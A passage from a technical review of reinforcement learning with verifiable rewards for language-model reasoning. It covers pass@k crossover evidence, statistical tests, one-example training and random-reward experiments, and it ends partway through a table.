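The SimpleRL-Zoo models were all trained with GRPO, so the pattern might have been specific to that algorithm. To check, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, which differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO, for example, estimates it with a second network, while RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and held out another 821 for testing. Each training step used 128 problems with eight rollouts each, and there was no KL penalty.

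The sampling efficiency gap summarises the results as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. A gap of zero would mean that the trained model solves, on average, the same share of problems in one attempt as the base model solves in 256.

| Model | Omni-MATH held-out, pass@1 | Omni-MATH held-out, pass@256 | Gap | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 | 96.2 |
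| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 | 96.4 |

On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, all six algorithms closed only 14 to 18 points of the original 59-point gap, leaving more than 40. The remaining gap is only 21 to 23 points on MATH-500, an easier test on which one attempt succeeds about three-quarters of the time. Yue and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are far from optimal even at sharpening abilities the model already has.

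The gap depends on the choice of 256 attempts, since a larger $k$ would widen it. Closing the gap is also a demanding standard, because it could require the trained model to always solve every problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts.

The same figures don't support the strongest version of the paper's claim, that base models consistently overtake trained ones on every benchmark. At $k = 256$, all six trained models are ahead of the base model on MATH-500, but only by one to six problems out of 500. The base model already reaches 96.2% on that test, which leaves little room for a larger lead. Three of the six are also slightly ahead on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. Overall, these models and their base model seem about level at 256 attempts.

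### What happens as training continues

Yue and colleagues then ran GRPO for longer on the same 2,000 problems.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

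Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell by 2 points. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that longer training narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

In the held-out columns, pass@1 rose by 14.9 points over the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by 0.8 points, or about seven of the 821 problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 more points and pass@256 fell by another 4.4. By the end, the model had gone through the same 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Most of the loss in pass@256 therefore came after most of the gain in pass@1, while the model was improving mainly on problems it had already practised. This looks more like overfitting to a small training set than an unavoidable effect of raising accuracy, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' account of overtraining.

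Two changes to the training recipe had opposite effects on pass@k at large $k$. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved it slightly, although the base model still scored higher. That run stopped after 220 steps for lack of computing power. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point. In theory, a penalty this small would hardly restrain the model, since the formula for the optimum favors correct answers over wrong ones by a factor of $e^{1000}$. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger penalties, and the drop in pass@128 remains unexplained.

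### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models trained from it, the reinforcement-learning version from Oat-Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. The distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's over the whole range of $k$. This result matters because the measure itself would be suspect if the base model beat every trained model at large $k$.

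So pass@k can show an expansion when one occurs, and a model of this size can learn patterns that it didn't produce within the sampling budget if they come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues describe this as distillation introducing new knowledge, whereas they see RLVR as bounded by the base model.

The comparison is less clean as a test of training methods because the two models learned from different information. The distilled model learned from a large body of reasoning by a much larger and stronger model, whereas the Oat-Zero model had only its own rollouts and a checker. Changing the information while keeping the method fixed might make just as much difference. The teacher, R1, is also partly a product of reinforcement learning, and the student's gains can't show whether that training created new abilities in R1 or only sharpened those it had from pretraining.

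### How far the claim reaches

Reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies elsewhere, most famously the 37th move in a game of Go played by the program AlphaGo. Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models might differ. First, the number of possible answers is far larger than the number of possible games of Go. Second, training starts from a pretrained model, which makes reward possible but also confines most samples to familiar patterns, because departures from them usually produce nonsense and get no reward. On their project page, they roughly estimate that reinforcement learning with millions of samples might find a solution that has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance of being sampled, but is very unlikely to find one with a 1 in 10 billion chance.

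Those odds assume that the probability stays put until the first success, which transfer from related problems can prevent.

The paper's strongest claims go further than its experiments support, but its conclusion is more careful, limiting the finding to current RLVR methods and leaving open whether more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. On the project page, the researchers write that "we're not making such a strong claim" as that reinforcement learning can't incentivise reasoning beyond the base model, and that larger models and more training data could change the result. In their NeurIPS talk, they say that current gains "rarely expand" what a model can solve, and that open-source RLVR "may not yet deliver" an AlphaGo moment.

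The choice of models also limits the findings. The paper's models are open, have at most 32 billion parameters, and were trained on modest sets of problems. The code and visual experiments started from models that had already had instruction training, because open projects had found reinforcement learning on purely pretrained models unstable or ineffective for those tasks. A crossover in those experiments therefore can't show what pretraining alone supplies.

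In the talk, Yue and colleagues report that the conclusion also held in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that Mistral trained with RLVR alone. They also said in 2025 that they were comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero, which would test the claim on a training run with millions of rollouts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *ProRL* that the limit comes from stopping training too early and that longer training expands what a model can solve.

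## When the pass@k crossover is real, and what causes it

Yue and colleagues take the base model's lead at large $k$ as a sign that training has narrowed what the model can solve. But the base model may instead reach some of its correct answers by luck, or the lead may come from sampling noise and the limit on answer length.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a flawed argument can still end in the right number, and one such answer in 1,024 is enough for a problem to count as solved.

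Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an answer only if its reasoning is correct too. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the usual pass@k formula with $D$, the number of answers that are right in both respects, in place of the number of correct answers:

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-D}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

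One example is a 2024 AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the problem doesn't say, and still got the right answer, 480.

Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model distilled from a later version of R1. They told it to go through each solution step by step, list any calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts or missing steps, and end with a yes or a no. It graded every solution three times. They plotted the results under three rules, which accepted a solution if it got at least one yes, a majority or all three, and checked some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

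They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained from it with RLVR. On plain pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead at every $K$ up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more persuasive because that contest came out after the base model's training data ended. But only these two tests, with 30 problems each, support the claim of a gain at all values of $K$. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and the AMC, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

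The grading may also favour the trained model. Three verdicts from the same grader remove only its random errors, so if it misreads an argument the same way each time, all three will be wrong. It also treats missing steps as errors, which could count against a base model that writes short solutions, even when their ideas are sound.

Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for lucky guesses on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Luck seems to have helped both models about equally, though six AIME problems are too few to rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues measured.

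Code is a better test because a program must pass every unit test, which is nearly impossible by guesswork, and no one has to grade the reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one on code too, but other results differ. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron developers' report that their model kept its lead over its base model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. Yang found no supported crossover for two 1.5-billion-parameter models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base model's lead on the AIME, but they can't explain the crossovers in code.

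Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, although the reward depends only on the answer. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. For large groups, the average advantage of a sound rollout is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

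where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$. Even so, when the researchers repeated DAPO's training, accuracy on most of the easier training problems was close to 100% after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. The proof is also compatible with sharpening, since it only shows that sound reasoning becomes more frequent on the problems the model practises.

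### Noise and the token limit

On a 30-problem test, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small lead may be due to chance. Error bars at each $k$ don't settle this, because the estimates for nearby values, such as $k = 100$ and $k = 101$, use the same sampled answers and nearly always err in the same direction. A lead that holds over a wide range of $k$ may therefore amount to a single piece of evidence.

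Yang instead tests the whole difference curve, measured on the same problems for both models:

$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k^{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k^{\text{base}}$$

The method gives each problem a random weight, uses that weight at every $k$, and records how far the curve moves over 4,000 repetitions. This produces a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the whole band is above zero at some smaller $k$ and below zero at some larger one.

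Yang applied the test to nine public models trained with RLVR, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training set of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Four of the nine were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of all four visibly crossed, but only the model trained from Qwen2.5-7B passed the test, with a band that fell below zero at $k = 114$ by less than a tenth of a point. None of the nine passed after a correction for testing several models at once.

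A test that fails to detect a crossover doesn't show that there was none. In Yang's simulations, the test would miss a loss of the size estimated for ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model at 16,000 tokens about four times in five. The three larger Qwen models from SimpleRL-Zoo were 1.7 to 2.5 points behind their base models at 128 attempts, which is consistent with real losses too small to confirm with 1,000 problems. Adding problems would help more than collecting more answers to each one. For DeepScaleR, a test with a million answers spread over 4,000 problems would detect the loss 88% of the time under a strict threshold, compared with 49% for the same number spread over 1,000.

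The token limit matters because an attempt that reaches it without a final answer counts as wrong. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, but always needs more than 10,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,000 it scores zero, and a trained model that can no longer solve the problem seems to have lost nothing. DeepScaleR's results on the same 1,000 problems show how much this can change:

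| Token limit | Base answers that hit the limit | Trained answers that hit the limit | Trained model's lead at $k = 1$ | Trained model's lead at largest $k$ | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points ($k = 64$) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points ($k = 256$) | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points ($k = 64$) | Supported |

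The tightest limit hid the crossover and more than doubled the apparent gain on a single attempt.

A token limit can also create a loss if it cuts off the trained model's answers more often than the base model's. In Yang's code tests with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 50% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers. Both trained models scored below the base model at every $k$ up to 64, although they had shown no such loss at 8,000 tokens. Truncation probably doesn't explain Yue and colleagues' mathematics results. Even at 8,000 tokens, fewer than 2% of answers from the three larger Qwen pairs hit the limit, and the base models hit it more often.

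For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set, raised the token limit to about 32,000 and drew 128 answers per problem from each model. The base models were Qwen models already distilled from R1. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL's, showed supported crossovers, leading their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 points on one attempt and trailing it by about 2 points at 128. Of two 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron stayed ahead of its base model throughout and Skywork-OR1 ended level with its own. The models also differ in their training, so we can't attribute the contrast to size alone, but the results show that some crossovers are real and that long reasoning training doesn't always produce one.

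### Problems of equal difficulty diverge

The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved the first 105 times and the second not at all. To check whether this was luck, Yang split the trained model's answers into two halves. The first problem had 53 successes out of 64 in one half and 52 in the other, and the second had none in either. If problems with equal base success rates had ended up with equal rates after training, about 5% of all 1,060 problems would be expected to fall outside the range allowed for sampling noise, but 38% did.

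Such a spread lowers pass@k at large $k$ even if average accuracy stays the same. Take two problems with a success rate of 1%, each with a pass@256 of about 92%. If training raises one to 1.99% and lowers the other to 0.01%, the average success rate is still 1%, but the average pass@256 falls to 51%. Coverage can therefore shrink while average accuracy on hard problems improves, as Yang finds.

The losses come from what Yang calls locked problems, which the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. They made up 33 of the 1,060 problems for each of the two models with a supported crossover. Removing them eliminates the crossovers, but at $k = 128$ this is guaranteed, because a problem counts as a loss there only if it is locked.

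The trained models' answers are better evidence. More than 99% of their attempts at locked problems ended normally with a final answer, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed. In both models, one wrong answer accounted for more than half of the attempts, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that had not locked. In half the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

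Some problems probably appear locked only by chance. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, 59% had no success under DeepScaleR and 44% had none under ProRL, while the others improved by a median factor of seven. A problem whose true success rate stayed at 1 in 128 would show no success in another 128 attempts 37% of the time. But chance can't explain every locked problem. In the 16,000-token test of ProRL, 13 of 22 still had no success after 4,352 attempts, which puts their success rates below roughly 0.07%.

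Yang's explanation depends on how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training also favours answers that are already likely, for example by squaring every answer's probability and rescaling. Take a correct answer that starts with a probability of 10%. If the other 90% is on one wrong answer, squaring cuts the correct answer to 1.2%. If the 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, the correct answer rises to 53%. The reward then raises both figures, but from very different starting points. The repeated wrong answers fit this explanation, though they would fit better if they matched the base model's most likely answer more than half the time.

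To test how firmly the model was stuck, Yang took nine locked problems and had ProRL continue from the opening of a correct base-model solution to each. None of the 288 attempts at each length up to 128 tokens succeeded. With 2,048 tokens, 2.3% succeeded, and with 4,096 tokens, 17.2% did. On one problem, the model found the step that the naive solution misses, expressed doubt about it, and went back to the naive answer, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts. So a bad first step doesn't fully explain the error.

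Yang also trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to compare methods from the same starting point. Four used GRPO for 100 updates, with different group sizes or KL penalties. A fifth used supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems, sampling 256 answers to each and another 4,096 to each of the 700 hardest. Each GRPO model fell behind the base model somewhere between $k = 178$ and $k = 234$ and was still 10 to 17 problems behind at $k = 4{,}096$. The fine-tuned model gained about half as much as the GRPO models on one attempt, but it never fell behind the base model and was 24 problems ahead of it at $k = 4{,}096$.

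Only one of the four GRPO crossovers passes Yang's full test. At $k = 4{,}096$, none of the four deficits is clearly different from zero, but the fine-tuned model's lead is. As with distillation, however, fine-tuning had the advantage of solutions from outside the model. GRPO also made the model's answers far less varied. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18 different final answers per problem, the fine-tuned model about 9 and the GRPO models about 4.

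### Missed solutions and interference

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the loss to correct solutions that training never samples. If none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, the problem gives no training signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems make the model's answers less varied, so a rare correct solution can disappear before it earns a reward. In Zhou's simplified version, the model commits to the correct kind of answer above a threshold and to a wrong kind below it.

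If this account is right, losses should be concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but often solves at least once in 256. Zhou reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, over three training runs, and tests a remedy. On problems the base model fails in all eight attempts, the remedy replaces the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This raised pass@256 from 68.3 with plain GRPO to 73.0, above the base model's 69.1, and also raised pass@1.

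These figures may be unreliable. Zhou counts 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 overall, and these counts can't both be right if they describe the same set of problems. Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 for plain GRPO, averaged over three runs of 1,000 steps, also match to the decimal the results Yue and colleagues published for a run of 150 steps.

As Yang objects, a threshold on the base success rate also can't explain why two problems that both started at 14 in 128 ended so far apart. At that rate, 60% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one correct answer, so the solution wasn't especially hard to find. More importantly, models don't practise on held-out test problems, so training can affect performance on them only through updates on other problems.

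Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, directly study this route, harmful transfer, in which a training step that raises success on one problem lowers it on another. They measured how each update changed the probability of solutions the base model had written for problems outside the current batch. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of the correct solutions. Pass@256, averaged over four tests, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Larger drops in probability between two checkpoints also went with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation doesn't prove causation, since the probability of an old solution also falls when the model replaces it with a different correct one.

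Their clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math, which solves some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, so training favoured it and code became rare. On the Minerva test, however, code had been more accurate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. This is close to the trade-off between specialised strategies that Liu assumes.

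The loss also depends on the training recipe. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for making the base model's solutions less likely. Across three models and four benchmarks, plain GRPO beat the base model at the largest $k$ in 2 of 12 comparisons, and their method did so in 9. Several of the differences are small, and half the comparisons use 30-problem benchmarks, so Yang's stricter test might not confirm them all.

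Interference explains how a model can lose the ability to solve problems it never practised, and missed samples explain why training may not restore a rare solution once its probability has dropped. Yang accepts both as possible causes of the divergence. Neither can yet be used to predict which problems a model will lose and not recover.

### New solutions alongside losses

At $k = 128$, $D(k)$ is the number of problems that only the trained model solved, minus the number that only the base model solved, divided by the total. Yang's figures for the losses and for $D(128)$ therefore also give the number of newly solved problems:

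| Trained model | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 |

The two models with a supported crossover each solved 11 or 12 problems that their base model had failed in all 128 attempts, so a model can solve new problems even when it loses more than it gains. Skywork-OR1 tied with its base model, but it gained about 20 problems and lost about 20 others.

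The newly solved problems also do not prove that training created an ability. The base model could probably already solve some of them. With further sampling, for example, it solved all four of the AIME problems that AceReason-Nemotron had seemed to gain.

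## Training on one or a few examples

If RLVR mainly makes a model use abilities it already has, it shouldn't need many training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training on a single problem. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, solved 36.0% of MATH-500 before this training. After training on one geometry problem about a circle, it solved 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the full set.

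### A problem the model could nearly solve

To choose which problems to use, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each one in every pass. Because GRPO learns only from differences in reward, they then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied, and the circle problem came 13th.

The top-ranked problem, which they studied most closely, is about wind on a sail. The pressure $P$ is proportional to the sail's area $A$ times the cube of the wind speed $V$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the model has to find the speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet:

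$$k = \frac{4}{2 \times 8^3} = \frac{1}{256}, \qquad V = \sqrt[3]{\frac{32 \times 256}{4}} = \sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.7$$

The training set gives the problem's answer as 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Before training, the model usually got as far as the cube root, and 57.8% of its 128 sampled answers were 12.7 or 12.70, while 6.3% were 12.8. The model seems to have had little mathematics to learn from this problem, but training on it alone raised MATH-500 accuracy to 72.8% and the six-test average to 35.0%.

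The ranking matters less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them, including the one ranked last, raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. One of the two exceptions had a wrong answer in the training set and the other was too hard for the model, so neither produced much reward. A problem's subject also didn't reliably predict which subjects would improve most. Training on a precalculus problem brought number theory accuracy to 82.3%, while training on one of the number theory problems brought it only to 66.1%.

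The model mastered both the wind and the circle problem before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the wind problem, the six-test average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. These gains are surprising because GRPO gets no signal from a group of eight correct rollouts. Wang and colleagues attribute them to an entropy bonus in the training objective, which favours more evenly spread token probabilities. They suggest that the bonus causes occasional mistakes, which restore the signal. On this hypothesis, the model keeps trying variations, and training on the mastered problem penalises those that break a working solution. Without the bonus, the scores improved little after step 150.

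After about 1,400 steps of training on the wind problem, the model's answers to that problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems stayed readable. Nearly all of this late training would count as overtraining by Chen and colleagues' account, but Wang and colleagues report only average accuracy, so we don't know whether pass@k at large $k$ fell.

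### Which part of the training matters

Wang and colleagues then changed the training objective piece by piece, always using the wind problem. The table gives each version's best score on each test.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| KL penalty and weight decay only | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Reward only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Full objective, answer 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Full objective, answer 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
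| Full objective, answer 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Full objective, answer 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4 | 8.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters, makes little difference. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay, so Wang and colleagues take this result to rule it out as the explanation.

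The last two rows are almost the same experiment. In both, the model gains about 28 points without ever earning a reward, which looks like a refutation of the whole method. The model never answers 929725, so the reward gives no signal, leaving the entropy bonus to produce the gain. The false answer 4 is worse because the model sometimes guesses it, and training then teaches it to give that answer every time.

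The entropy bonus probably helps by stopping the model from repeating itself. About 40% of the untrained model's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition. In response to one cubic equation, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Such a loop requires the next token to be nearly certain, so slightly flatter probabilities could break it. The benefit is short-lived. The score of 63.4% came after 20 steps, and further training on the bonus alone made the output random and reduced accuracy to zero. The benefit also hardly carries over to the AIME, where rewarding right answers raises the score by roughly a factor of two or more.

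### Learning to finish and box an answer

The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, mathematical markup the checker can find. Before reinforcement learning, the model did so on only about 60% of MATH-500 problems. To measure how much of the gain comes from fixing this, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong.

Training on the wind problem with this format reward raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the reward for correct answers. So about 80% of the gain on that test, and two-thirds of the gain in the six-test average, came without any information about correctness. The proportions were similar when training used the full set of 1,209 problems, which means the effect comes from the base model rather than from training on one example. In the abstract of the published version,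 Wang and colleagues report that their best single problem produced a gain beyond format correction of 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on average.

"Format" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the checker was missing few correct answers. The checker gave the untrained model 36.0%, and a second model, QwQ-32B, gave it 35.8% when judging whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, boxed or not. The untrained model was failing to reach an answer at all, and training taught it to do so.

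Some evidence suggests that the remaining gain is more than better formatting. Between steps 60 and 1,860, the share of boxed answers fell from 97.4% to 94.2%, while accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0%. That rise is only 21 problems, with one answer sampled for each, and the later checkpoint has the best MATH-500 score, so part of the rise may be luck. A better test replaced the wind problem with its hardest step, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$". The six-test average then reached 30.0%, barely above the 28.7% from the format reward on the full set, while the whole problem gave 35.0%. Training on a problem with several steps seems to help the model in a way that training on a single calculation doesn't.

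A prompt can also produce much of this gain without any training. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution written by the model itself in front of each test question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the same problem. It worked less well for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 59.0%.

### Other models

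Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the wind problem on five other models. These are averages over the six tests:

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
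| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

Only the two Qwen2.5-Math base models show large gains from training on one problem. The instruction-trained version of the smaller model starts at 35.6%, about the score its base model reaches after training on one problem, and then gains very little. For Meta's Llama model, training on one problem works nearly as well as training on the full set, but only because neither helps much. Almost every Llama run began to get worse before step 200.

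Training the distilled model on one problem raised its score by 6.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the full set. The one-problem run deteriorated after about 100 steps, while training on 16 problems reached 47.9%. Even these gains may come partly from the model finishing more answers within the length limit. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and a similar limit cut off many of this model's answers in Yang's tests.

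*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that one example is enough only in favourable cases. One-example training substantially improved both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of logic task that suited their existing abilities, but hardly helped on harder logic problems. So the effect isn't confined to Qwen, but it does seem to need a model that is already good at the task.

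*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports that a "One-Shot RL" baseline raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 37.8% to 43.5%, compared with 49.6% for ordinary GRPO. The baseline's Llama result is hard to trust because the stated average of 17.6 doesn't match the six scores beside it, which average 23.4, and five of those six are identical to the scores of the paper's own method. The baseline may also use a different procedure from Wang and colleagues'.

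### Starting scores that are too low

If the starting score is too low, the reported gain is too large. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including Wang and colleagues', and compared the papers' scores for untrained models with official or standardised ones. Most of the papers had starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly.

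Their first case is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a paper mainly about rewards unrelated to correctness. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, while the standardised figure is 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the reported gain from training on one example falls from 24.4 points to about 9, the gain from a format reward from 16.4 to about 1, and the gain from rewarding correct answers from 28.8 to about 14. Wang and colleagues reported a starting score of 51.0% for the same model, so their gain from training on one problem would be about 15 points instead of 28 if measured the same way.

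The prompt may explain much of the difference. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about the score it already had before that training when tested without the official chat template (the fixed text that normally surrounds a question). In Wang and colleagues' own tests, saving the 1.5-billion-parameter model at a higher numerical precision before reinforcement learning also raised its MATH-500 score, from 36.0% to 39.6%.

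The standardised figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who re-tested published models under common conditions. They found that changing the random seed alone could move a model's score on the 2024 AIME by up to 15 points, and that reinforcement learning gave distilled models little or no statistically significant gain. It helped base models such as Qwen2.5-Math more, though their results often remained below those of the instruction-trained versions.

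Chandak and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, because it tests the untrained and trained models under different settings. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score as well. The researchers concede that some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models were given none, but they reply that training for better reasoning should at least beat a prompt improvement that requires no training. That seems a fair standard for claims about new abilities, but measuring the true gain would require testing each model under the settings that suit it best.

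Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training can make a model answer confidently where it used to abstain, which raises accuracy without improving its reasoning.

### Few examples, many rollouts

Training on one example still took a lot of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 rollouts a step. The wind-problem run reached its best MATH-500 score at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million rollouts and nearly 15,000 parameter updates. That is more than a third as many rollouts as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though the model was far smaller and wrote shorter answers. By average score, the run peaked at step 1,540, about when the run on 1,209 problems did (step 1,560). Wang and colleagues say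 that using one example doesn't reduce computation and may require more.

The experiment limits how much information entered through the training data. LIMO and s1, both from 2025, also used little data, but they are Qwen2.5 models trained by supervised fine-tuning on small, carefully chosen sets of worked solutions. One version of s1 learned from reasoning written by R1, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied only one question and a slightly wrong numerical answer.

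"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" concludes that the reasoning ability was already in the base model. Success with so little data doesn't prove this by itself, because a great deal of practice against a short rule can create an ability. A Go program can learn to play well from the rules alone by playing itself millions of times. The comparison is weak, though, because a Go program faces a stronger opponent as it improves, whereas the single training problem, about wind pressure, stayed the same and the model had mastered it within 100 steps. Elicitation is the more likely explanation for most of the gain, especially since a prompt or a format reward recovers so much of it.

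The early part of the run is better evidence of what a little training does. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8% in the first 60 steps, which used about 61,000 rollouts, and by another 4.2 points over the remaining 1,800 steps. The share of boxed answers had also peaked by step 60.

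## Training with random or wrong rewards

A reward for boxed answers doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, but it still teaches the model how to format them. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested random rewards, which carry no information even about format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

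They ran GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR's training problems and changed only the reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
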